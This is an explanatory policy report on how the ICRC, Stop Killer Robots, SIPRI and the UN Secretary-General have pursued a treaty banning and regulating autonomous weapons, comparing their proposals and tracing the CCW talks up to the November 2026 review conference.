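# The Red Cross, Stop Killer Robots and Supportive States on Autonomous Weapons

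## How the ICRC came to support a treaty on autonomous weapons

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Since May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization based in Geneva, has asked governments to adopt a treaty that bans some of these weapons and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations (NGOs), also wants a treaty, as do many states. Austria has worked harder for one than most. Governments discuss these weapons mainly under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, where any member can block a decision. In June 2026 the ICRC (2026) called on states to use that convention's review conference to launch negotiations. The conference met in November and ended without a mandate to negotiate.

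### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on who chooses the target. In the position and background paper it issued on 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) describes a weapon that works from a "target profile", a generalized pattern of sensor data representing what its user wants to hit. The pattern might be the shape of a military vehicle or the movement of a person, as the ICRC adviser Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. After someone launches or switches on the weapon, its sensors scan the surroundings, and it fires when something matches the profile. The user has chosen a kind of target and a rough area, but does not know which vehicle the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. By contrast, the operator of a remote-controlled drone picks the target and fires at it.

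The ICRC's definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, and many existing weapons meet it. Warships carry systems that shoot down incoming missiles on their own, some tanks have similar protection, and certain loitering munitions circle over an area until they detect a radar. Davison calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons", which makes sense if pressure on a plate counts as a very crude target profile. The remote-controlled sentry guns at some borders fell just outside the definition in 2021. They could pick out human targets by themselves, but to the ICRC's knowledge an operator still had to authorize the shot. A software upgrade, or even just a change of military doctrine, would make them meet the definition. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, the political scientists Rosert and Sauer (2020) see this as a problem for campaigners, because autonomy is a function that engineers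 can add to almost any weapon, which leaves no single recognizable object to stigmatize.

The danger is that a weapon's target profile can match the wrong thing. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, the speech that launched the ICRC's 2021 position, ICRC president Peter Maurer imagined a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports of a similar shape. It starts striking every bus over a wide area, and its user cannot switch it off. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to spare the wounded and the surrendering, and to refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. It is hard for users to make these judgements about targets they have not chosen.

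### The organizations and the forum

The ICRC is a private Swiss association, but the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of IHL, give it wartime tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. It takes no side, and it talks confidentially with armed forces on all sides because it needs their consent to reach the people it protects. It also helps prepare new rules of IHL, including rules on weapons. It is an observer in the talks on autonomous weapons, so it can speak and submit papers, such as its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), but it cannot vote.

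National Societies, such as the Norwegian Red Cross, are legally separate from the ICRC and try to influence their own governments. According to Davison and Sverre in *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons*, they meet foreign and defence ministries and appear at parliamentary hearings. In 2013 the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement called on states to "fully consider the potential humanitarian impact" of autonomous weapons. By 2022 that language looked dated, and the ICRC and the Norwegian Red Cross held a workshop on whether the Movement needed a common position.

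Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013, according to its *About Us* page. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. At the end of 2025 it had 301 member organizations in 76 countries (*Annual Report 2025*, 2025). Its standard is "meaningful human control", a term that the British NGO Article 36 brought into the debate. Under this standard, a person must understand the system and its setting well enough to judge, limit and answer for an attack.

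The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which researches arms and conflict, wrote a 2020 report with the ICRC on human control. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of the UN secretariat, provides support for the diplomatic meetings. Austria takes part in the talks. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states that supported the campaign's call for a ban, and Austria was the only EU member among them.

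The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), called High Contracting Parties, have discussed "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the UN's name for the subject, since 2014. The CCW is a framework treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over the discussions in 2017. Decisions need consensus, though Rosert and Sauer point out that this is a tradition and that the convention does not strictly require it. In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of the major military powers, but the resolution does not bind them. Supporters want a "legally binding instrument", the diplomatic term for a treaty or a protocol to one.

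### Ten years of getting there

The ICRC first raised its concerns publicly in 2011, when humanitarian opinion was still unsettled. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) cites Jakob Kellenberger, ICRC president until 2012, among influential figures who suggested that robotic weapons might reduce collateral damage caused by human error. The ICRC's journal also published the opposing view, in an issue on new technologies and warfare with articles by Stop Killer Robots campaign members Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash. The campaign's announcement of the issue, *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*, noted that the ICRC was still "considering its position". An ICRC representative had attended the campaign's first NGO conference, in London in April 2013, as an observer.

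In March 2014 the ICRC brought 21 states and 13 independent experts together in Geneva. They agreed that IHL applied to autonomous weapons but disagreed about whether it was enough. When asked around that time whether it supported a ban or a moratorium, the ICRC replied in *Autonomous weapon systems* that it had "not joined these calls for now". Its statement to the first CCW meeting that May, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), consists largely of questions, including whether armies needed such weapons at all if remote control could do the same job.

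From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on international limits, but it left open whether these should take the form of law, policy standards or shared practice. It held a second expert meeting in March 2016, reported in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). In April 2018 it concluded, in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, that the ethical concerns were "most acute" for anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target people directly. That November, in *Autonomous weapons*, it urged states to work out what type and degree of human control the law and ethics require. By 2020 Rosert and Sauer saw the organization "inching closer and closer" to an open demand for new law.

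On 12 May 2021, the ICRC called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and its background paper explains why. Existing autonomous weapons were mostly used against objects such as missiles and radars, for short periods, away from civilians and under supervision. But militaries were increasingly interested in using them against more kinds of target, over wider areas, for longer and in cities. Machine learning added what the paper calls "unpredictability by design", because even the designers may be unable to explain what will trigger a strike.

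The ICRC believed existing law did not answer all the questions raised by autonomous weapons. A tank is a military objective by nature and remains one while the weapon searches for targets, but a person's status can change. A soldier can surrender between launch and strike, and civilians take part in hostilities in so many ways that no target profile could capture who is a lawful target at a given moment. New rules would spell out how IHL applies and address an ethical objection that IHL does not settle, that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies. The ICRC also took timing into account, as successive GGE chairs had reported growing agreement among states and a CCW review conference was due later in 2021.

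The paper also challenges the argument that machines might obey the law better than soldiers do. It says the proper comparison is between people using weapons whose targets they choose and people using weapons whose targets they do not choose. This is a useful correction, because in both cases the legal duties fall on people. But the paper also asserts, without field data, that autonomous weapons reduce precision. A year earlier, Rosert and Sauer had acknowledged that technical progress might make such weapons at least as compliant with IHL as remote-controlled ones. If that happened, the case against autonomous weapons would have to rest mainly on the ethical objection.

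### "Killer robot ban"

Campaigners were delighted. Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* opens with the news that the ICRC wants governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. The lawyer Brian Cox, a critic of the ICRC's position, also called it a ban in his title, *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating Past Mistakes*.

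The text is narrower than the headline. It proposes to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to regulate all others. A ship's missile defence would stay legal, within limits. The headline is wrong as a summary of this position, though it can be defended if "killer robot" means a machine that targets people. Human Rights Watch itself mentions rules to "prohibit and regulate" in its second paragraph. The headline was out of date even for the campaign, since Stop Killer Robots' *Membership Procedures* (2021) give the goal as a treaty "prohibiting and regulating autonomous weapons".

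In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36, a member of the campaign's steering committee, identifies three parts in the ICRC's document, two prohibitions plus regulation, and finds similar thinking in the campaign's own treaty proposals and in an opinion by the French defence ministry's ethics committee. Diplomats now call the combination of bans and regulation a two-tier approach. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One in *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* that the position drew on both the advocacy groups and the US government, which preferred to rely on existing law. He expected the argument to shift to what words like "unpredictable" mean.

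Human Rights Watch and Article 36 also cited a UN expert panel's report on Libya, which seemed to contradict the ICRC's statement that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use other than landmines. According to Human Rights Watch, Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had "hunted down" fighters there. But the passage Article 36 quotes at length is vaguer, attributing the attacks to combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It doesn't establish what struck whom or whether any weapon chose its own target.

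### Does a treaty need the ICRC?

Human Rights Watch thought the decision might be a turning point, because states had adopted no international arms treaty in recent decades without the ICRC's support and participation. Taken literally, this claim is too broad, because the United States and Russia signed the New START nuclear treaty in 2010 without the ICRC. The claim holds up much better for treaties that ban or restrict weapons on humanitarian grounds. The usual example is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines.

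The ICRC contributed a great deal to the 1997 landmine ban. Its field hospitals supplied data on the injured, and Rosert and Sauer record that it joined a public advocacy campaign for the first time in its history while continuing its discreet diplomacy. Yet it had also worked for limits on landmines before 1980, and that effort produced only a weak CCW protocol. The 1997 effort differed in having a mass movement of NGOs, started by three smaller groups, and a Canadian-led negotiation outside the CCW that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. ICRC support seems almost necessary for a treaty of this kind, but it is clearly not sufficient.

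The landmine ban also supports the ICRC's legal case. States outlawed landmines because the victim sets them off, and the 2021 paper cites this as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons triggered by their human victims. The ICRC's methods, though, look more like those it used on blinding lasers. It held four expert meetings on lasers between 1989 and 1991 and relied on expertise instead of shaming governments. The United States went from opposing a ban to backing one, and CCW members adopted the ban in 1995.

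*Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter 2011) argues that the best-connected organizations in a network largely decide which weapons attract a campaign, and it identifies the ICRC and Human Rights Watch as the two gatekeepers in disarmament. Carpenter covers the killer robots campaign in a later book, *"Lost" Causes*, and more briefly in *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review. By her account, a few academics had warned about the weapons since 2004, but other NGOs had ignored them. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, and within a month nine organizations had joined a steering committee.

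One gatekeeper other than the ICRC was enough to start the campaign. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that gatekeepers have that much control, and attribute more influence to professionals who take their issues with them when they move between organizations. The campaign did need the ICRC's help with governments. Scharre expected many states to "take their cues" from the ICRC.

### Beside the campaign

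The ICRC has never joined Stop Killer Robots. It is not listed in the campaign's *Member organisations*, and the campaign's annual report names it with governments and UN agencies as a body the campaign "works closely with". The membership rules alone would make joining awkward, because members must commit to work for the campaign's treaty goal and the steering committee can expel one that fundamentally changes its position. The ICRC addresses its recommendations to all states and, as Maurer said at the launch, it is for states to decide whether to adopt new rules.

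Neutrality is probably the larger reason. The ICRC can still advocate in public, as it did on landmines, but joining a coalition that presses governments by name would make it harder to keep talking to their armies. The ICRC explains its thinking to soldiers directly, for instance in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, where it bases its role in the talks on its mandate to assist and protect victims of armed conflict.

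The same caution shows in the 2021 position, which offers to work with governments, armed forces, scientists and industry but does not mention campaign groups. In its footnotes, however, the ICRC cites Human Rights Watch's 2012 report and an Article 36 paper on targeting people to support its ethical case. In public, the ICRC keeps little distance from Stop Killer Robots. ICRC speakers joined the campaign's panels at the UN in New York in May and October 2025, the second hosted jointly with Austria. Nicole van Rooijen, who became the campaign's executive director in January 2025, had spent more than a decade at the ICRC.

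## What the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots each want banned and regulated

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots ask governments for similar treaties. In 2024 each sent the UN Secretary-General an outline, the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* and Stop Killer Robots' submission of the same title. Both follow the two-tier approach and would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately control and those that target people. The ICRC would put tighter limits on which objects the remaining weapons may attack, while Stop Killer Robots pays more attention to uses outside war.

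| | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention after activation | Weapons that apply force in response to sensor inputs, without an immediate human command |
| Ban on weapons people cannot control | Applies if users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapon's functioning and effects | Applies if the weapon does not allow meaningful human control |
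| Ban on targeting people | In all circumstances | In all circumstances, even under meaningful human control |
| Rules for other autonomous weapons | Military objectives by nature only; no civilians present; limits on time, area and number of strikes; supervision and deactivation | Users understand the weapon and its setting, can predict its effects, and can limit its time and area of operation |
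| Contexts | Mainly armed conflict, with warnings about law enforcement | Armed conflict, policing and border control |

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and the one on the Stop Killer Robots website are almost identical, and neither requires AI. Both exclude software that recommends targets to an officer. The campaign cites Israel's use of such software in Gaza as a warning, but acknowledges that the software isn't an autonomous weapon.

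### Control and predictability

The ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon unless its user can understand, predict and explain how it will work, particularly what will trigger a strike, and can predict and limit its effects. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper the ICRC published in October 2025 and updated that December, explains the legal reasoning. Under IHL, people have to judge whether an attack is lawful before they launch it. The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because nobody intervenes afterwards. The user therefore has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. On this view, activating a weapon with unknown triggers is "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins.

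The ICRC is particularly worried about weapons that keep learning after launch, because what triggers them can change, and about swarms whose members interact in ways nobody programmed. Its ban would also cover an otherwise predictable weapon used in a place where its effects are hard to predict. For example, a munition that reliably recognizes a certain troop carrier may be predictable in an empty desert but much less so in a town full of similar trucks.

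Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. Its examples include weapons whose location or running time nobody can limit, and weapons that can switch to a new type of target without a person's approval. Weapons would also have to be predictable and reliable, and users would have to be able to explain afterwards what happened. The campaign's *Statement on Box V* (2026) told the GGE that meaningful accountability is impossible without meaningful human control.

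The ICRC's test and the campaign's would exclude most of the same weapons, but not quite all. One example is an anti-vehicle weapon with a simple trigger and no off switch, which stays live for years. The campaign would ban it because nobody can limit how long it operates. The ICRC might not call it unpredictable, because its user knows exactly what will set it off, but would still rule it out by requiring limits on duration and a way for the weapon to deactivate.

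Testing is a harder problem for both proposals. An army can learn what triggers a simple munition by firing it at many dummy targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), another statement to the GGE, cautions that realistic simulations are indicative only for simpler, deterministic weapons. If that is right, many weapons that rely on complex machine learning could fall under the bans however well they performed in trials. Much would depend on how certain a user has to be, which the terms "sufficiently" and "meaningful" leave undefined.

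The ICRC has been flexible about the wording. It told the Secretary-General that human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the treaty did not list it as a requirement. But by 18 November 2026 it was using "meaningful human control" in the headline of a statement. Stop Killer Robots cares more about the principle behind the phrase. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), its August briefing for governments, warned that talks focused on legal compliance could play down the importance of human control. The campaign wants a person to make a moral judgement about an attack as well as a legal one.

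### People as targets

Both organizations would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons outright. The ICRC's proposed wording resembles the landmine ban in covering weapons that fire at the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, but it also covers any weapon whose target profile represents people. States could not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use such weapons.

The 2025 paper illustrates the ICRC's legal argument that no target profile can capture who is a lawful target. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and shoot. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to negotiate. A civilian stealing weapons from a base loses protection from attack during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it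 is to sell them. The ICRC also warns that swarms could kill everyone in a unit, including soldiers already wounded or trying to surrender. Depending on the circumstances, that could violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

The ICRC argues on ethical grounds that killing by a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed.

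Stop Killer Robots puts dignity first. Its *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) objects to converting people into data for a machine to sort, and says the ban should apply even when the user has meaningful human control. The campaign also cites algorithmic bias, which the ICRC's case does not depend on. Armies might build target profiles around race, gender or age, and the weapons might make more mistakes with marginalized groups. The campaign believes developers can reduce such bias but not eliminate it.

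The campaign also argues on legal grounds that a weapon that tried to pick out particular people would need the case-by-case judgement that IHL requires, and that one that attacked everyone in an area would risk being indiscriminate. It says that declaring the area closed to civilians would be an unreliable safeguard and would shift the burden of avoiding harm onto them.

The argument from dignity doesn't quite match the scope of the ban. A munition that uses a machine process to select and destroy a tank also kills the crew. The campaign would not necessarily ban this weapon, because its target profile represents the vehicle and not the people inside. The ICRC makes the same distinction. Its legal argument, that a person's status can change much faster than a tank's, is a better reason for it.

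### Could machines do better than soldiers?

The main objection to the ban is that machines might obey the law better than soldiers do. Machines don't panic or take revenge, and they can hold fire without fearing for their lives. The ICRC tried to answer this objection in 2021. Russia made a broader version of the argument at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

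The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) replies briefly that people who promote new weapons often promise they will be more humane and precise, yet today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a good reason to distrust the promise, but it doesn't refute the objection. Commanders in those conflicts made many choices about where to fire and which weapons to use, so the overall destruction cannot show how an anti-personnel autonomous weapon would compare with a rifleman.

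The ICRC gives a stronger answer in its 2025 position paper, where it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which these weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Even at a trench line with no civilians for miles, the weapon would have to recognize soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The ICRC's judgement depends on what technology can do, so better technology could weaken it.

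Both organizations point out that most armies' current practice already complies with the proposed ban. That may change, and in August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans autonomously, as ABC News reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The ICRC wants states to act before that happens, as they did when they banned blinding lasers. It says anti-personnel mines remain partly because some military powers will not give them up before their potential adversaries do.

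### Which objects may a weapon attack?

Under IHL, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Tanks and military radars qualify by nature. A hotel can qualify by use while troops are staying in it, and a bridge can qualify because enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, because a hotel or a bridge can lose its military role while the weapon is still searching for a target.

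This restriction goes beyond existing law, which lets soldiers attack the hotel while it is a military objective, provided they follow the other rules. Under the ICRC's proposal, they could still attack it with a weapon whose target they chose themselves. The restriction would matter a lot to an army whose opponents drive ordinary pickup trucks. The ICRC thinks the danger lies in such cases, because a weapon set to attack trucks that soldiers have taken over could hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

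Stop Killer Robots doesn't ask for the same restriction in its published policy or its 2024 submission. It focuses on what the user knows and can control. Under that approach, a commander with good enough information could, in principle, use an autonomous weapon against a civilian type of vehicle used for a military purpose.

The ICRC would also limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, over how large an area and how many times it can strike. As far as feasible, a person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralize itself. The ICRC's 2025 paper would also confine these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. In its 2024 draft, the ICRC had asked for measures that included avoiding "concentrations" of civilians, a much weaker condition. Under the 2025 wording,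 a single occupied farmhouse could rule out an attack, which it probably wouldn't have done under the 2024 draft.

### One munition, three targets

Suppose an army can load a loitering munition with different target profiles. If the target is a military radar, both proposals could allow the attack. The ICRC would want a limited area and period, no civilians nearby, a cap on the number of strikes and, if feasible, an operator able to call the munition off. The campaign would want the operator to know how the munition recognizes the radar and what else in the area could produce similar sensor readings. The strike might kill the radar's crew, but the ban on targeting people would not apply, because the target profile represents equipment.

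A civilian bus might carry troops to the front in the morning and return to its normal route by noon. While it carries the troops, it can be a military objective by use. The ICRC would forbid attacking it with this munition even then, because a bus is never a military objective by nature. A drone operator who watched the soldiers board could still attack it, subject to the usual rules on harm to civilians.

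The campaign's answer would depend on where and how long the munition searched. If it spent all day looking for buses of that shape across a province, its user could not know which one it would hit, and so would lack meaningful human control. If it searched a closed military road for ten minutes, the user might well have enough control to satisfy the campaign's rules, so the two proposals could differ in that narrow case.

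Both proposals would ban the munition if its target profile represented people carrying rifles. Some of those people might be civilian guards or hunters, and a wounded soldier might still be holding a weapon. The campaign would object even if everyone in the area were an enemy soldier and an operator was ready to abort the attack. The ban would not apply if the operator chose each target and authorized each shot, because the weapon would not be working autonomously. It also might not apply if the riflemen were in an armoured personnel carrier and the munition searched for the vehicle.

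### Policing and borders

The ICRC argues mainly from IHL, and it explicitly excluded law enforcement from its 2025 paper. Stop Killer Robots has long warned about police forces and border guards. It also criticizes military AI more broadly, and its August 2026 briefing cites reports linking such systems to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza. These concerns extend beyond its proposed treaty, which would not cover software that only advises people on targets.

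The two organizations have moved closer together on policing. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) warns that anti-personnel autonomous weapons, once developed, could spread to law enforcement, criminals and terrorists. The ICRC thinks police use of these weapons would probably violate human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. A ban on developing them could therefore protect people outside war, even if the treaty's other rules applied only in armed conflict.

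### The GGE's draft

Since 2024 the GGE had worked from a "rolling text", its chair's evolving draft of elements for an instrument. The prohibitions in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, mostly restated existing law. For example, they ruled out inherently indiscriminate weapons and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The text also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with measures such as limits on target types, duration and area. It did not ban targeting people. Human Rights Watch asked for that ban, an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, and the restoration of a deleted passage on predictability.

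The draft report the chair circulated in July 2026 included requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but dropped a restriction on the kind of object that autonomous weapons could attack. The ICRC describes the dropped provision as limiting targets to military objectives by nature, although the December text had used the vaguer phrase "military objects".

In its August working paper, the ICRC nevertheless called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, but it did not consider the text good enough to become a treaty and proposed two additions. Paragraph 35 bis would prohibit the development and use of anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and paragraph 36(b) bis would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. ("Bis" marks a paragraph inserted after an existing one.) The ICRC's 2024 version of the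 ban had also covered production, stockpiling and transfer.

Stop Killer Robots also accepted the draft as a starting point, but planned to seek the ban on targeting people during negotiations. Human Rights Watch took the same approach. In its statement of 1 September (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026), it asked states to adopt the existing draft or a stronger one and said this ban could wait. This was a reasonable tactic in a group that needed consensus, though governments opposed to the ban could later argue that it had never been part of the agreed text.

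The draft then became weaker. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph because some delegations thought the word "shall" sounded like treaty language, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria said the paragraph covered manufacturing, among other matters, and the ICRC had listed it as one that states must keep. The final text also omitted earlier references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as Human Rights Watch reported in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

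The loss of predictability from the text set back both proposals, because the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons depends on it and the campaign counts it as a condition of meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The November review conference did not agree on a mandate to begin them, as Swiss law professor Andreas Ziegler (2026) records in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. On 3 December the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which urged states to return to the proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

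## The ICRC's work with SIPRI and the United Nations

A year before calling for a treaty, the ICRC published a report with SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, on how people can keep control of autonomous weapons. The report contains most of the limits the ICRC now proposes but no call for a treaty, and SIPRI's later studies don't contain one either. At the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres is a political ally of the ICRC and has twice joined its president in calling for a treaty. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, serves every member state, including those that oppose a treaty.

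### Three kinds of control

In June 2019 SIPRI and the ICRC brought experts to Stockholm for two days to work out what human control over an autonomous weapon means in practice. Peter Asaro and Richard Moyes of the Stop Killer Robots campaign took part. The group discussed fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air, varying details such as the target profile, the sensors and the presence of civilians, and found that no single set of controls suited every case.

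The resulting report came out a year later. In it, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set two general requirements. Users must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do in the place where they use it, and they must have enough influence over it for the attack to reflect their own judgement. Three kinds of control help them meet these requirements:

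- **Controls on the weapon** restrict what it can attack, where, for how long and with how much force. A fail-safe can switch it off, recall it or destroy it if it malfunctions or leaves its area.
- **Controls on the environment** keep civilians away. A navy can declare an exclusion zone, and an army can put up barriers and warning signs.
- **Controls through human-machine interaction** let an operator watch the weapon, veto a strike or deactivate it.

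Militaries would usually need all three, because each can fail. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to assess each one, so it matters more that the defence system fires only at missiles and that the surrounding area is clear. An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, which makes the fail-safe more important. Operators also lose concentration and trust machines too much. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a supposedly remote-controlled weapon is really autonomous if its operators approve every target as a formality.

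The ICRC's 2021 position has a counterpart to each of these controls.

| | Joint report, 2020 | ICRC position, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Users are reasonably certain of the weapon's effects | Ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
| Objects as targets | Limits on target types; typical military objects such as tanks raise fewer concerns | Limits on target types, such as allowing only military objectives by nature |
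| Time, area and force | Limits on running time, area and effects | Limits on duration, area and scale of use |
| Surroundings | Use the weapon where there are no civilians, or keep them out | Limits on situations of use, such as allowing only places without civilians or civilian objects |
| Supervision | Operators can supervise, intervene and deactivate | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation |
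| People as targets | Closer human control, perhaps full remote control | Ban |

The two documents differ most on weapons that target people. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues thought such weapons would probably need human supervision or even remote control in all circumstances, because a person's status can change quickly. A weapon under full remote control isn't autonomous, so this reasoning comes close to supporting a ban, but they did not propose one. Like the ICRC at the time, they left open whether states should adopt "rules, standards or best practices". When SIPRI (2020) announced the report, it mentioned a new treaty as one possible form for the controls.

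The joint report's influence on the ICRC is harder to judge. The 2021 position names it as an example of the studies behind the recommendations and cites it several times in the notes, including on the ethics of targeting people. But the ICRC had already held a round-table on the subject in June 2018 and published its own report on human control in August 2019. Of the joint report's four authors, Neil Davison represented the ICRC in the UN talks, and Netta Goussac worked for it until 2020, when she joined SIPRI. Ideas may well have passed from the ICRC into the joint report as much as the other way round. The likeness between the report and the ICRC's rules is good evidence that the rules grew out of detailed work on how armies use weapons, but it doesn't show what the ICRC would have proposed without SIPRI.

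### SIPRI analyses the options

SIPRI has since studied how a two-tier approach might work, without campaigning for a treaty. In January 2024 it invited 22 experts, including government lawyers and ICRC staff, to discuss two imaginary loitering munitions, one that attacked armoured vehicles and one that attacked people. The organizers varied the target, the surroundings and the technology, and asked which uses the participants would accept. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) describes the results as "pointers" for policymakers rather than definitive answers.

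The participants agreed on very little that states should ban outright. They came closest to agreeing on a ban for weapons that keep learning to recognize targets while in use, which the ICRC also singles out as a danger. Some judged a weapon by its results and asked whether it might comply with IHL better than the alternatives. Others thought the law required human judgement however good the technology became. Several thought weapons that target people might be lawful but said they would not use them, for ethical reasons they seldom explained.

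This counts against the ICRC's legal case for a ban on targeting people, because most of the participants were IHL lawyers, who should have found that case persuasive if it were decisive. However, a workshop of 22 people is weak evidence of what governments would accept, and Bruun acknowledges that the workshop's design favoured legal questions over ethical ones.

Participants found it easier to agree on what users should know and do. Users should understand what triggers the weapon and how often it fails, and should have recent information about civilian movements, including beyond the target area. Bruun also suggests that states could restrict dangerous combinations instead of single features. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already does this by forbidding their use from aircraft against a military target within a concentration of civilians. A similar rule could keep autonomous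 weapons that rely on machine learning out of towns but allow them against warships in the open sea. Governments that reject the ICRC's broader restrictions might find this easier to accept, though commanders would have to apply a more complicated rule.

A year later, Blanchard and Goussac of SIPRI interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group. Their report, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), "does not advocate a single solution". They consider it misleading to present the debate as a choice between negotiating a treaty and doing nothing, since states could also adopt a political declaration, publish guidance on existing law or set up a panel of experts. Many interviewees nevertheless expected a treaty to have the greatest effect, and some worried that governments would see no need to go further after adopting a declaration. Blanchard, in *A false choice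 risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, later asked states to be more open about which of these steps they would support.

SIPRI researchers Blanchard and Goussac recommend that states wanting any kind of instrument, binding or not, build on the GGE's rolling text. The ICRC also recommends building on that text, but only as a step towards a treaty. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the joint report and both of these later studies. All three publications carry a notice that SIPRI's governing board is not responsible for the views in them. A government that opposes a treaty can therefore use SIPRI's work, or send a lawyer to its workshops, without appearing to support the ICRC's position.

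### Two appeals with the Secretary-General

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly asked world leaders to start negotiating a treaty and to finish by 2026. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* quotes much of the appeal. The appeal proposes limits on the place, time and duration of use, the types of target and the scale of force. It also asks for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation", which is almost exactly the wording of the ICRC's 2021 position, so Guterres was backing the ICRC's approach in some detail.

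The 2023 appeal also calls for a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot predict. Its example is a weapon controlled by machine learning, which it describes as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That description is loose, because engineers can train a system and then stop it from changing before anyone uses it. A better reason for concern is that its users might still be unable to predict what it will do.

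Guterres and Spoljaric issued a second appeal on 25 August 2026. In 2023 they had called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that states should not cross. In the new text, published by the ICRC, they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The new appeal is more urgent but less specific about what a treaty should contain. They called for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" without listing them, and did not mention machine learning or set a date for finishing. The chair of the Geneva talks had already told Al-Monitor (2026) in March that states would realistically miss the 2026 deadline.

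The appeals also differ on where states should negotiate. In the first, as UN News reports it, Guterres and Spoljaric mentioned past discussions in the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly, but did not choose a forum for the treaty. In the second, they called the CCW's November review conference "the clearest path available". This gave governments a specific decision to take within three months, but at a meeting where a single state could block it.

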